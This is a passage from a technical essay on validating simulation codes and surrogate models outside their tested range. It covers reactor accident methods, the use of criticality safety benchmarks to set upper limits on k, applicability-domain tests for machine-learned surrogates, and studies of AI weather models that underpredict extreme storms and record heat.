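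Wilks's formula partly avoids the problem because it lets analysts vary many inputs together and calculate afterwards which ones mattered most. For Zion, the influential inputs included the pressure in the containment building and the heat the fuel produces after shutdown. Neither is among the six processes the CSAU experts ranked highly, although CSAU also considers the plant's operating conditions in a separate step.

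Analysts still have to choose the inputs and their ranges. Kovtonyuk, Petruzzi and D'Auria point out in *Error Sources Considered in the "UMAE Driven" CIAU Methodology* (2011) that a plant model can have around 100,000 inputs, of which analysts vary a few dozen. In BEMUSE, some teams with too little experience of testing the code set ranges by judgement and made them too narrow. If the experts overlook a process and the code omits it, the calculated uncertainty doesn't include its effect, however many runs the analyst makes.

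Whole-system tests provide some protection, because a process missing from the code should make its predictions disagree with the experiment, as happened at LOBI. This works only if the process also occurs in the small facility and its effect is large enough to notice.

Users of the University of Pisa's method, which Kovtonyuk and colleagues describe, collect the differences between code and experiment from facilities of several sizes instead of choosing inputs. If the tests are similar enough to the accident, they apply those errors to the plant. The errors include the effects of processes that nobody listed. The method requires a large database and assumes that the error doesn't depend on size. Mascari and colleagues say that this may be true of current codes, but TRAC's error on coolant bypass changed direction between the small facilities and the full-size one.

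### Later rules and new reactors

Carlson (2003), in *Realistic Large Break LOCA Methodology*, explains that the US NRC's guide for realistic calculations accepts CSAU but does not require it. He describes a version by Framatome, a reactor and fuel supplier, which used 130 tests of separate processes and 6 tests of whole systems. For a sample four-loop plant, the highest of 59 runs gave a peak temperature of 919 °C. Framatome addressed scaling mainly by arguing that its heat-transfer tests had used full-size fuel assemblies and that UPTF had covered the main flow processes at full size.

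Carlson calls a code's range of applicability "subjective" and says the range needs a technical basis. The NRC asked 139 formal questions about the method, but its only questions about the range of applicability concerned the heat-transfer correlations. It approved the method in April 2003.

In 2005 the NRC published Regulatory Guide 1.203, which sets out a broader process for developing and assessing an *evaluation model*, meaning the code and everything else needed to apply it to an accident. Developers first define what the model must do, which includes ranking the phenomena. They then collect the experiments, build the model and assess whether it is adequate. Mascari and colleagues explain that scaling analysis guides the model's development and testing in this process, while CSAU treats scaling distortion as an uncertainty to quantify. According to Nuclear Engineering International,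 Westinghouse has since developed a realistic method that covers breaks of all sizes, whereas earlier methods treated large and small breaks separately.

New reactor designs need new experiments because their important processes can differ from those in earlier designs. *Scaling up assessment of natural circulation phenomena in integral Small Modular Reactor* deals with MASLWR, the concept behind the NuScale reactor. MASLWR has no pumps to drive coolant through the core. The water circulates because hot water rises and cooler water sinks, both in normal operation and in accidents. A test facility at Oregon State University provides data on this circulation for checking codes.

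The force that drives such a flow is small and depends on the height of the loop, so a shorter facility or one with too much friction can distort it badly. The evidence could become better than for older designs in one respect, because operators of a full-size reactor of this kind can measure the circulation every day and compare it with the code. That would test whether the code extrapolates correctly to full size in normal operation, though not during the boiling and falling pressure of an accident.

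## Benchmark experiments: the area of applicability in criticality safety

Specialists in nuclear criticality safety work to ensure that uranium or plutonium in a factory, storage rack or transport cask never starts a chain reaction by accident. They can test their calculations on real chain reactions, whereas reactor engineers can't stage a severe accident at full size. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, while the rest escape or are absorbed by nuclei that don't split.

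Criticality safety analysts calculate the *multiplication factor* k, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The chain reaction dies out if k is below 1, sustains itself if k is exactly 1, which physicists call critical, and grows if k is above 1. Water can raise k because it slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more easily. Analysts therefore calculate k for flooding and other plausible mishaps as well as for normal conditions.

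Criticality safety programs simulate the paths of many neutrons. Tables of nuclear data give the chance that a neutron with a given energy will split a nucleus, bounce off it or stay in it. With modern programs, errors in these tables usually affect k more than approximations in the program do.

Analysts measure the resulting error using *critical experiments*, in which operators add fuel or water to a laboratory assembly, or move its parts closer together, until the chain reaction just sustains itself. The true k is then about 1, so a calculated value of 0.995 is about 0.005 too low. An international handbook describes more than 5,000 of these experiments in enough detail for others to model them, according to slides from WANDA (2024), a workshop on nuclear data. Experiments that have passed a review like the handbook's are called benchmarks.

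### The upper limit on k

A calculated k of 0.99 doesn't prove that a storage rack is safe, because the calculation could be too low by more than 0.01. NRC's *Guide for Validation of Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculational Methodology* (2001) therefore sets a lower limit:

upper limit = 1 + bias − bias uncertainty − subcritical margin − extension margin

The bias is the average calculated k for the experiments, minus 1. The bias uncertainty is the scatter of the results multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of experiments, such as 2.9 for ten and 2.1 for fifty. The factor is chosen to give 95% confidence that at least 95% of similar critical systems would have a calculated k above the average minus this uncertainty. This assumes that the new system belongs to the same family as the experiments.

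The subcritical margin is at least 0.02. The extension margin is zero if the system lies within the *area of applicability*, the range of materials, geometry and neutron energies that the experiments cover. The following numbers are illustrative.

| | Inside the area | Outside the area |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Bias | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Bias uncertainty | −0.007 | −0.007 |
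| Subcritical margin | −0.020 | −0.020 |
| Extension margin | 0 | −0.010 |
| Upper limit | 0.968 | 0.958 |

Suppose the calculated k for a rack is 0.962, including an allowance of two standard deviations for the randomness of the simulation. The rack passes if it is inside the area of applicability and fails if it is outside, because the formula requires a larger safety margin for extrapolation. An operator whose rack fails can space the containers farther apart or look for more relevant experiments. Requiring a larger margin for extrapolation may also be useful for AI world models.

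A positive bias means that the program tends to overestimate k, so the formula would raise the limit. With a bias of +0.005 and the other numbers unchanged, the limit inside the area would be 0.978. The guide sets a positive bias to zero, which gives a limit of 0.973, because the higher limit would be unsafe if the program overestimated k by less for the new system.

The NRC's *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods* (April 2025) points out that this concern applies to any bias. If the analyst estimates a bias of −0.005 and the true bias is −0.010, the limit is too high by 0.005, just as it would be if the analyst took credit for a positive bias of 0.005 and the true bias were zero. The US standard allows credit for a positive bias when the benchmarks are very similar to the application, but the NRC has generally not accepted it.

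### Building the area of applicability

The analyst starts by listing the important features of the system, in normal conditions and after mishaps, and searches for experiments with similar features. The ranges that the chosen experiments actually cover become the area of applicability. The analyst then compares the system with each range and documents the result. The 2001 guide includes a table of tolerances for the search, such as these:

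| Feature | Tolerance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 as a share of the uranium | ±1.5 percentage points for shares of 2 to 5%, ±5 for 10 to 20%, ±10 for 80 to 100% | For 90%, experiments with 80 to 100% |
| Atoms of moderator (the material that slows neutrons) per fissile atom | ±20% | For a ratio of 100, experiments with 80 to 120 |
| Mean chord length, which is four times the volume divided by the surface area | ±50% for shapes without hollows | For a sphere with a radius of 15 cm, 10 to 30 cm |
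| Energy of the neutrons | Same broad class | For a system with fast neutrons, experiments with fast neutrons |

The benchmark handbook calls neutrons "thermal" below 0.625 electronvolts, "fast" above 100,000 electronvolts and "intermediate" in between. It assigns a system to the energy class whose neutrons cause at least half of its fissions.

Experienced specialists chose the tolerances, and the guide says the tolerances had to be conservative for everyone to agree. It permits other values if the analyst can justify them. The tolerances are therefore expert judgements about how far a bias carries over, not measured limits. Experiments can meet them and still leave gaps in the range. If the moderator ratio runs from 0 to 5,000 but nearly all the experiments are near the two ends, the guide calls interpolation between the ends questionable.

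Going 5 to 10% beyond the area counts as a large extrapolation and requires an extension margin. Beyond 10%, the analyst should generally add experiments. This is strict compared with pipe flow, where one formula worked reasonably well far outside the data used to fit it. One reason is that nuclear data can change sharply with neutron energy. Adding water to a system changes the energies of its neutrons, so the calculation may start to depend on data that the experiments never tested. The minimum subcritical margin is also only 0.02, which leaves little room for error.

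To choose the extension margin, analysts vary only the feature in question and look for a trend. For example, the experiments might use solutions of uranium oxyfluoride when the factory handles uranyl nitrate. Calculations for both solutions show how strongly k depends on the difference. But if the data for nitrogen are wrong, the calculations won't reveal the error, so the margin also depends on judgement. In the guide's worked example, the extension margin is 0.03, which is larger than the subcritical margin.

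### Trends and wide interpolation

An average bias can hide a trend. The guide's example has 25 calculated values of k with an average of 0.9998, which suggests almost no bias. But the values fall as the amount of hydrogen rises, along the line

k = 1.0097 − 0.0000286x

where x is the number of hydrogen atoms per atom of uranium-235. At the highest ratio tested, 972, the line gives 0.982, so the bias there is −0.018. With a subcritical margin of 0.02 and no extension, the average leads to an upper limit of 0.956, while the trend leads to 0.932 at this ratio. A very wet system with a calculated k of 0.94 would pass the first limit and fail the second. The 2025 report accordingly advises analysts to look for trends before they use an average.

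A trend line can also mislead if it connects experiments that have little in common. Fast neutrons cause most of the fissions in highly enriched uranium metal, whereas slow neutrons cause most of them in solutions of that uranium in ordinary water. The average bias in the 2025 report is +0.0012 for the metal, −0.0038 for the solutions and −0.0013 for both together. An analyst who pools the two sets to cover a whole factory gets a bias for solutions that is 0.0025 too favourable.

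The error is larger for a solution in heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. The neutrons causing fission in this solution have an average energy of 13.42 electronvolts, between the values for the metal and the ordinary solutions. A trend line through both groups predicts a bias of −0.0022. The true bias is −0.0125, so the prediction is wrong by about 0.010, or half the minimum subcritical margin.

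The 2025 report calls this *wide interpolation*. The heavy-water system is within the range of average energies but differs from the experiments on either side. Metal and ordinary solutions depend on almost completely different parts of the fission data, and experiments in ordinary water don't test how neutrons scatter off heavy hydrogen. Existing guidance suggests interpolating over less than 20% of a parameter's value, though the report warns against treating this as a purely mathematical rule.

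NRC's *Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analyses Applied to Criticality Safety Validation* (1999) describes a similar problem with dry uranium oxide containing 11% uranium-235. Trends based on moderation or average neutron energy predicted that the calculated k would be about 0.5% too high. These trends pooled highly enriched systems, for which k was about 1% too low, with moderately enriched ones, for which it was about 2% too high. Trends that accounted for which nuclear data mattered predicted an overestimate of 1 to 2%. Pooling did no harm here because the true overestimate was larger than the pooled trends predicted, but for a dry, highly enriched system it would have hidden an underestimate of 1%.

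### Similarity by shared nuclear data

The 1999 report proposed comparing systems by the nuclear data that their k depends on. A program first calculates the *sensitivity* of k to each item of data, meaning the percentage change in k for a 1% change in that item. It combines the sensitivities with estimates of how uncertain each item is, and calculates a correlation:

c_k = σ²_AE / (σ_A σ_E)

Here σ_A is the uncertainty in k for the application (the rack or cask) due to the nuclear data, σ_E is the same for the experiment, and σ²_AE is their covariance, which measures how much the two uncertainties come from the same data. If c_k is 1, any error in the data shifts both values of k in the same direction and in a fixed proportion. TSUNAMI, a set of programs from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, calculates c_k. Oak Ridge has treated experiments with values above 0.9 as similar to the application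 and those between 0.8 and 0.9 as marginally similar. The 1999 report recommends about 20 benchmarks with values of at least 0.8 for a conventional trend analysis.

Suppose that only two items of data matter. An error of 1% in the fission data changes k by 0.3% in both the application and the experiment. An error of 1% in the data for heavy hydrogen changes k by 0.2% in the application and has no effect on the experiment, which contains none. If the fission data are uncertain by 1% and the heavy-hydrogen data by 0.5%, and the two errors are independent, then

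c_k = 0.3² / (√(0.3² + 0.1²) × 0.3) = 0.95

and the experiment counts as similar. If physicists later decide that the heavy-hydrogen data are uncertain by 3%, c_k falls to 0.45, although neither system has changed.

Something similar has happened with experiments on mixed uranium and plutonium fuel. According to the 2025 report, a few of them had values above 0.8 for spent fuel from pressurized water reactors. After an update to the uncertainty estimates, only experiments from a French series designed to imitate spent fuel remained above 0.8. With a later set of estimates, some of the others were above 0.8 again. The report describes these uncertainty estimates as less mature than the nuclear data themselves.

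The index can also understate the importance of a safety feature. A boron panel that absorbs nearly every slow neutron reaching it will do so even if the boron data are slightly wrong. The calculation is therefore not very sensitive to those data, and an experiment without such a panel can have a high c_k. Analysts may still have to show that the calculation handles the panel correctly.

An experiment and an application can have different biases even when c_k is 1. Seo, Abdel-Khalik and colleagues explain in *Comparative Analysis of Standard and Advanced USL Methodologies for Nuclear Criticality Safety* that the index leaves out the size of the sensitivities. If the application is twice as sensitive as the experiment to every item of data, c_k is 1, but a bias of −0.005 in the experiment corresponds to −0.010 in the application. Averaging the experiments' biases would then give a limit that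 is too high.

### Whisper and a test with a known answer

Whisper, a program from Los Alamos National Laboratory, automates much of this work. It selects from a library of over 1,000 experiments and gives more weight to those with a higher c_k. By default, it keeps adding experiments until their total weight reaches

25 + 100 × (1 − the highest c_k)

so the target is 30 if the best match has a c_k of 0.95, and 45 if it has 0.80. Whisper then uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate how large the worst error could be. It adds 0.005 for undetected errors in the software and a further margin for the nuclear data, and leaves the analyst to add any margin specific to the application. The 2025 report considers the method conservative, but notes that it had not yet had a thorough review for general use at sites that the NRC licenses.

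Seo and colleagues tested Whisper and other methods on an invented problem with two items of nuclear data and 40 experiments. They chose the errors in the data, so they knew the true bias in the application was −0.0144. The standard method, which averages the experiments, estimated the bias at −0.0064. Its total allowance for bias and uncertainty was 0.0152, enough to cover the true bias, but it covered only 76% of the remaining uncertainty instead of the intended 95%. Whisper's allowance was 0.0202 and covered nearly all of the remaining uncertainty.

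The 76% figure probably understates the standard method's coverage. Seo and colleagues multiplied the scatter by 1.65, which is correct only if the analyst knows the average and the scatter exactly. The NRC's factor for 40 experiments is 2.125, which would raise the allowance to 0.0177 and the coverage to more than 99%. The poor estimate of the bias is a more serious problem. The method compensated for it only because the experiments differed so much that their results scattered widely.

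The most accurate method in this test adjusted the nuclear data to fit all the experiments and used the adjusted data to predict the application's bias. The 1999 report recommended this approach when no experiment has a c_k of 0.8 or more, since several dissimilar experiments can each test a different part of the data. The 2025 report does not yet accept it as the primary method. The method depends on the immature uncertainty estimates and on knowing how the errors in different experiments are related. Seo and colleagues could specify both in their invented problem.

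### Experiments that share the same errors

Laboratories usually perform critical experiments in series, with the same fuel and equipment, because this is cheaper and shows the effect of changing one feature. If the fuel contains slightly less plutonium than recorded, the calculated k will be too high for the whole series, and the analyst may blame the program for an error in the records. The error won't show up as scatter, because it shifts all the results together.

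NRC's *Validation of keff Calculations for Extended BWR Burnup Credit* (2018) shows how much validation can depend on one series of experiments. It searched 1,643 experiments for those with a c_k of at least 0.8 with casks of spent fuel from boiling-water reactors. When the calculation included only uranium, plutonium and other heavy elements, 172 experiments qualified for moderately used fuel and 173 for heavily used fuel. When it also included the main fission products, the numbers fell to 68 and 126, all from the French series of 156 assemblies with the same fuel.

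For n experiments whose errors all have the same correlation ρ with each other, the average is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experiments. With a correlation of 0.1, the 68 experiments are worth about nine independent ones, and with 0.5 they are worth two. These correlations are illustrative. The 2018 report says that changes in rod spacing and absorbers reduce the correlation within the French series, but that it isn't clear by how much. Analysts can also calculate widely different correlations for the same experiments, according to the 2025 report, and none of its standard methods for calculating the bias uncertainty takes correlation into account. The resulting limits can therefore be too high. The US standard recommends drawing benchmarks from several independent series, but for spent fuel there are few to choose from.

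The French fuel also contains no fission products, which absorb neutrons and lower k. To cover this gap, the 2018 report suggests an extra margin of 1% of their effect on k, or 1.5% if the fuel still contains gadolinium from its absorber rods. These figures come from the estimated uncertainty of the nuclear data. If the unvalidated materials lower k by 0.1, a 1% margin is only 0.001.

### Common faults

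The 2025 report lists six faults that its authors had seen in earlier validation work:

- *Unsuitable experiments*, such as those that lead to wide interpolation.
- *Too little analysis of trends*, as when an average hides the effect of water.
- *Mistakes in applying the bias or its uncertainty.* Some analysts have used the uncertainty of the average instead of the scatter around it, which makes the result about ten times too small with 100 experiments.
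- *Statistical methods whose requirements the data don't meet.* The usual factors assume that the results follow a normal distribution. Without this assumption, an analyst who relies on the lowest result needs at least 59 experiments, for the same reason as in Wilks's formula.
- *Gaps that nobody identifies.* Adding a few experiments with a missing material to a large collection doesn't close the gap, because they barely change the average.
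- *Poor documentation.* A reviewer should be able to reproduce the choice of experiments and see why the analyst rejected others.

Extra margin can't make up for a badly described system either. If the drawings show the wrong spacing between containers, the calculated k will be wrong even when the program has no bias.

### New designs with few benchmarks

Many new reactor designs use HALEU, which is uranium with between 5 and 20% uranium-235, while conventional power reactors use uranium with up to about 5%. According to the slides from WANDA, the handbook contains about 430 HALEU experiments, of which only about 19 appear relevant to reactors not cooled by ordinary water. Eleven of the 19 date from before 1980.

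Hiscox, Betzler and colleagues, in *Neutronic Benchmarking of Small Gas-Cooled Systems* (2021), found this shortage when they compared about 2,500 benchmarks with four possible cores for a small reactor. For one core, which used coated fuel particles and slow neutrons, no benchmark had a c_k above 0.8. They lowered the cut-off to 0.7 and found 36. They then estimated that the calculated k was 0.036 too high using a trend based on c_k, and 0.007 too high using one based on neutron energy.

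Five of the 36 experiments, all from one series, had suspiciously large errors. Their fuel was uranium oxide powder pressed in plastic bags, and the cans that held it had been slowly gaining weight. Without these five, both trends indicated that the calculated k was too low, by 0.011 and 0.003. The evidence therefore couldn't show even whether the calculated k was too high or too low. This matters for a reactor because its designers need k to reach 1 during operation.

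There were good reasons to doubt this series. But for the other cores, Hiscox and colleagues removed experiments from two more series, citing only their large errors. The US standard requires a physical reason for rejecting an outlier, because a large error may indicate that the nuclear data are wrong.

Analysts can sometimes do without a benchmark. If a rack contains an absorber that no relevant experiment has tested, they can leave it out of the model. This raises the calculated k, so if k is still below the limit, the absorber's data don't matter. Otherwise they can add a margin. For a panel with a lot of boron, the 2025 report suggests changing the amount of boron by 10% and using the effect on k as the margin, since 10% is well above the uncertainty in the relevant data, which is at most 2%.

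New experiments provide stronger evidence, but notes from an NRC workshop put the cost of one at $425,000 to $2.1 million and the time at two to four and a half years. DNCSH (2025), a joint project of the US Department of Energy and the NRC, reports that it has funded 16 proposals for HALEU benchmarks with $17 million. Nine turn existing experiments into benchmarks, five are new experiments with existing fuel, and two need new fuel. For a second round of about $6 million, the Department of Energy (2025) gave priority to experiments that would qualify for the handbook.

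Designers can also use c_k to plan an experiment. *Gradient-based optimization of nuclear criticality experiments using neural surrogate eigenvalue sensitivities* (2026) uses a neural network as a fast substitute for the full calculation and searches for arrangements that resemble the intended application. This could make each experiment more useful, although the search can only target similarities that are important according to the estimated uncertainties.

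Deimos, one of the new experiments, contains coated HALEU fuel particles in a graphite core. World Nuclear News' *LANL researchers complete HALEU criticality experiment* reports that researchers measured it at room temperature and then heated it to more than 93 °C. According to slides from WANDA (2026), a benchmark based on the original arrangements is forthcoming in the handbook. Measurements near these temperatures suit fuel in storage or transport. For a reactor core at 600 °C, the 2001 guide would require experiments within 100 degrees of that temperature.

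## Learned surrogates: statistical tests of where they hold

A surrogate is usually a formula or a neural network fitted to a simulation's results. The response surface in the CSAU demonstration was a simple surrogate. People build surrogates mainly for speed. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) write in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* that a trained AI weather model runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the best numerical models.

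A surrogate has to match its simulation, and the simulation has to match the world. If the surrogate is within 2 degrees of the simulation and the simulation is within 3 degrees of reality, the surrogate is within 5 degrees of reality. Where either match fails, we can't bound the surrogate's total error this way, although the two errors may cancel. The surrogate's usable domain is therefore at most the region where both matches hold, unless somebody checks the surrogate against the world directly.

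Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) note that ERA5 understates the strongest winds in tropical cyclones, so a network that matched it perfectly would do the same. They tested two networks that their developers had trained on ERA5 and then adjusted to newer data with stronger peak winds. The networks' peak winds were still too weak, and close to ERA5's. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a network that also learned from a database of historical cyclones. The paper reports that, for the track, intensity and size of storms from 2023 to 2025, the network had an average advantage of at least a day over leading operational models, which means roughly that its four-day forecasts were as good as their three-day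 ones.

### Convex hulls and high dimensions

A developer can compare a surrogate with its simulation wherever there is time to run both, but users also need to know whether the surrogate is accurate at points where nobody has run the simulation. The usual approach is to calculate a score for the new point x from the training points x₁ to xₙ and accept the prediction if the score is below a cutoff.

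The simplest check is whether each input lies within its own training range, which leaves empty corners like those in the pipe-flow data. A *convex hull* cuts off many of these corners. It contains every weighted average of the training points,

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) traces its use as a validity domain for neural networks to a 1994 paper by Courrieu. A hull can still contain large empty regions. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of training points on a circle, whose hull includes the whole empty middle.

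With many inputs, the hull has the opposite problem and excludes almost every new point. In a 100-dimensional ball, only 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the volume, or about 3 parts in 100,000, lies within 90% of the radius from the center. Nearly all points are close to the surface, and a hull around a finite sample misses most of that outer layer. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. The hull needs about 2^(d/2)/d training points to contain a typical new point, which is roughly 11 trillion for 100 dimensions.

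Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They reduced each of a million training photographs to a few numbers and counted how many new images fell inside the hull. The share was 81% with 10 numbers per image, 48% with 20 and 22% with 30. Since image-recognition networks still work well on new photographs, they conclude that being outside the hull is a poor guide to a network's accuracy.

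This is a good objection to using the hull for images, but it doesn't show that extrapolation is safe. The new photographs came from the same collections as the training ones, so they were outside the hull without being unusual. The hull is still practical for a surrogate with few inputs and many training points.

### Leverage, distance and density

*Leverage* comes from linear regression. It measures how far a point is from the centre of the training data, allowing for how widely the data spread in each direction:

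h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here X is the table of training inputs, with a column of ones for the constant term. A common cutoff for leverage is 3p/n, where p is the number of fitted coefficients and n is the number of training points. Suppose a straight line is fitted to five training points at 0 and five at 10. Leverage is lowest at 5, where there are no data, and all inputs from about −6 to 16 fall within the cutoff of 0.6.

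The *distance* to the nearest training point,

d(x) = min ‖x − xᵢ‖

does detect such gaps, but it depends on the units. Changing a pressure from bars to pascals multiplies its contribution by 100,000 unless the developer rescales the inputs. Schultz and colleagues add that there are many reasonable ways to define the distance to a set of points, and that a point near one stray training example can look as safe as a point near hundreds.

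Their own method uses *density*. A program places a small bump around each training point and adds the bumps up to get a density p(x). The score is

d(x) = 1 − p(x)/p_max

where p_max is the highest density at any training point. The score is 0 at that densest point and 1 where no bump reaches. This works for data in several separate clusters, but the developer has to choose the width of the bumps, and the density becomes uninformative when there are very many inputs.

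Leverage, distance and density use only the inputs. They can't show whether the simulation's output changes gently or abruptly near the new point.

### Variance, disagreement and conformal prediction

A *Gaussian process* is a surrogate that comes with its own estimate of uncertainty. It treats the simulation's output as a random function, and a formula called the kernel, k, says how closely the outputs at any two points are related. If the simulation has no random noise, the variance of the prediction is

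σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀK⁻¹kₓ

where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training points, and kₓ those between x and each training point. The variance grows away from the data. However, the simulation's results don't appear in this formula, and influence it only if the developer uses them to tune the kernel. If the kernel assumes a smoother function than the real one, the variance is too small where the output jumps.

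Another approach is to train several versions of a surrogate and measure how much they disagree:

s²(x) = Σ(f_m(x) − f̄(x))² / (M − 1)

Here f_m is one of M versions and f̄ is their average. Disagreement among the versions shows that the training data don't determine the answer. Versions with the same design and training data can share the same error, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

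*Conformal prediction* starts from measured errors. The developer keeps some points out of training and records the surrogate's error on each. Suppose there are 19 of these calibration points and the new point comes from the same source. Each of the 20 errors is then equally likely to be the largest, so the new error has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the other 19. More generally, with n calibration errors, let q be the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α) from the smallest, rounded up. The interval

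f(x) ± q

contains the simulation's value with a probability of at least 1 − α.

This guarantee holds for any surrogate, even a poor one, but it requires the points to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Forecasting a hurricane with a surrogate trained and calibrated on mild weather violates this requirement. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a 90% interval could be right on every ordinary day and wrong in every storm, provided storms make up no more than 10% of cases.

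### A spring with a stop

Suppose a simulation of a car's suspension spring gives a force of 20 newtons for each millimetre of compression. Beyond 50 millimetres, a rubber stop adds 200 newtons per millimetre. A developer runs the simulation at 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 millimetres and fits a straight line as the surrogate, which matches all six results exactly. At 60 millimetres the surrogate predicts 1,200 newtons, while the simulation gives 3,200. The table shows each test's result at 60 millimetres.

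| Test | Result at 60 mm | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Range or convex hull | Outside 0 to 50 mm | Reject |
| Leverage | 0.87, with a cutoff of 1 | Accept |
| Distance | 10 mm, the same as the gap between training points | Accept if the cutoff is that gap |
| Density, with bumps that reach 20 mm | 0.70 | Depends on the cutoff |
| Gaussian process that assumes a straight line | Variance of 0 | Accept |
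| Ensemble refitted to different subsets | Disagreement of 0 | Accept |
| Conformal prediction, calibrated between 0 and 50 mm | 1,200 ± 0 newtons | Accept |

The methods that estimate the error directly give the most confident results, because the surrogate had no error at any point the developer checked. The range check gives the right answer here, but it wouldn't detect unexpected behaviour inside the range. If the simulated spring had a catch that added 500 newtons between 23 and 27 millimetres, the training and calibration points could easily all fall outside that interval, and every test in the table would then accept a prediction at 25 millimetres. An engineer who has seen the drawing of the spring would know about both the stop and the catch.

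### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemical regulators have dealt with this problem for more than twenty years. Chemists use structure-activity models, fitted to substances that laboratories have already tested, to predict properties such as toxicity from a substance's molecular structure. In November 2004, OECD member countries agreed on the *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models*, under which each model should come with a defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, suitable measures of fit and predictive ability, and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. According to the notes, every such model is limited to certain chemical structures, physical properties and mechanisms of action.

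The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) added checks on individual predictions, because experience had shown that a valid model can still give an unacceptable prediction. The assessor checks that the input is correct, the substance is inside the domain, the prediction is reliable and the result suits the regulatory purpose. If the substance is clearly outside the domain, the assessment should normally stop there. It may continue if, for example, nobody can carry out an experiment but the regulator still needs a number. If the substance is near the edge of the domain, the assessor looks at other evidence, such as the model's accuracy on similar substances.

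The framework warns about models that search a molecule for fragments known to be harmful. If such a model finds none, it may predict that the substance has no effect, even if the molecule contains a harmful fragment that was missing from the training data. The assessor therefore has to check whether the model covers all parts of the molecule.

The framework doesn't prescribe a method for drawing the boundary. It also omits guidance on measuring accuracy for new substances, because scientists don't agree on how to do it. A model can therefore have a clearly written domain even when the evidence for its accuracy there is open to dispute.

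### Whether density predicts error

Schultz and colleagues tested their density score on four sets of materials data and one synthetic set, using four types of model for each. They kept whole clusters of similar examples out of training, so some test cases were very different from the training data. They counted a prediction as good if its error was smaller than the typical error from always guessing the average.

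When test cases were grouped by density score, the score perfectly separated groups with good average accuracy from groups with bad average accuracy in 16 of the 20 combinations. The researchers caution that they chose each cutoff to get the best result on the same data, which can make the method look better than it is. The score was less reliable for single predictions. With one model of steel strength, the best cutoff accepted every prediction, although only 49% were good.

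The results also depended heavily on the tolerance. On the synthetic data, 93% of the predictions accepted for one model met the original, lenient tolerance. When Schultz and colleagues made the tolerance 100 times stricter and chose a new cutoff, only 19% of the accepted predictions met it. A density cutoff that works for rough screening may be useless for a user who needs high accuracy.

They also examined uncertainty estimates based on disagreement within an ensemble. These generally became less accurate as the test cases became less like the training data, which is when users most need them. Developers have begun to use the density method routinely. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) describes models of 33 properties that label each new prediction as inside or outside the domain.

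### Weather models trained without the strongest storms

The clearest way to test extrapolation is to remove the extreme cases from the training data and then test the model on them. In a 2025 study, Sun and colleagues did this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They removed all samples in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly means all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5. For comparison, they trained other versions on the full data and on data with the same number of samples removed at random but the strong storms kept. Two more training sets left out strong storms from only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific. They trained five models on each of the five sets and tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

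The models trained on strong storms predicted the intensification fairly well. In the models trained without them, the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals, and when these models started from a storm that was already strong, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, Sun and colleagues ran these models from many slightly different starting conditions. Every forecast was of a moderate storm, with pressure above 980 hectopascals, so the spread of the ensemble didn't reveal the error.

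Ordinary accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem, because all the models had similar accuracy on global weather. A simple check on the worldwide range of pressure could also have accepted the Category 5 storms, because the reduced training data still contained many pressures below 988 hectopascals from cyclones outside the tropics. Those cyclones didn't help because they get their energy differently from tropical cyclones and have a different relation between wind and pressure.

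Removing strong storms from the training data for just one ocean hurt the forecasts much less. The models trained without strong storms in the western Pacific still forecast intensification there, and for 3 of the 13 storms they did about as well as the models trained on all the data. They had apparently learned from similar storms in other oceans.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found the same effect in a real forecast. In April 2024, 60 millimetres of rain fell around Dubai in 12 hours according to ERA5, while the maximum in the training data for that area was 33. The AI models GraphCast and AIFS both forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The researchers then trained GraphCast further on data in which they had capped the rain from similar weather systems outside Dubai at 30 millimetres. Its new forecast for Dubai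 was only slightly above 30, although it still forecast the winds and pressure well. GraphCast's original success had therefore depended on learning from heavier rain elsewhere, which the researchers call "translocation".

GraphCast also failed within the range of its training data. For five storms that dropped 90 to 100 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, it forecast 30 to 60, even though its training data included a similar storm that dropped 126. The researchers attribute this partly to the rarity of such storms and partly to the tendency of neural networks to smooth out small features. All these comparisons use ERA5, whose rainfall data have known shortcomings, so they measure agreement with the training data rather than with rain gauges.

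### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared forecasts of weather that broke the 1979–2017 record for its place and month. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, counting each grid cell and time separately. The leading physics-based forecast was more accurate than three AI models on records of heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times. The AI models underestimated heat records, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the temperature broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

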